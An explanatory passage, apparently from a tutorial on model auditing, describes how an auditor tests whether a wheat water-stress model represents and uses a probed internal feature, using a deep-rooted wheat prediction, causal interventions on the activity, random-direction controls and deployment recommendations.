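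The auditor tests *representation* by predicting a mistake. Some deep-rooted wheat has plenty of water in its leaves although the soil above its roots has been dry for weeks. The auditor picks fields of this wheat with high near-infrared reflectance and a three-week radar average as weak as in the unwatered halves. The model should score these fields near 62 if it relies on the average alone, or near 35 if it also requires low near-infrared reflectance. It scores them 59, so it treats a weak average as a sign of thirsty wheat even when the wheat is not thirsty.

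If the score had been near 35, she would have gone back to the table to look for another variable. Even though her prediction was right, she would reject the model if deep-rooted wheat covered much of the agency's land.

Finally, she tests *use* by changing the activity that the probe reads. On images of unwatered fields, she sets it to its typical value for watered ones, and the score falls from 62 to 38. Changing it half as much lowers the score to 50. Changes of the same size in random directions move the score by 3 points at most. If the random changes had moved the score as much, she would have no evidence that this activity in particular matters, and she would stop auditing the model's internals. If the first change had left the score near 62, she would change several directions together, in case another route carried the same information.

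Given these results, the agency could use the model for shallow-rooted wheat in the provinces it tested and send staff to check the deep-rooted fields. If the company retrains the model, the auditor should first repeat the tests on the split fields and the deep-rooted wheat. She will then need to train a new probe, because the old one may no longer measure the right activity.
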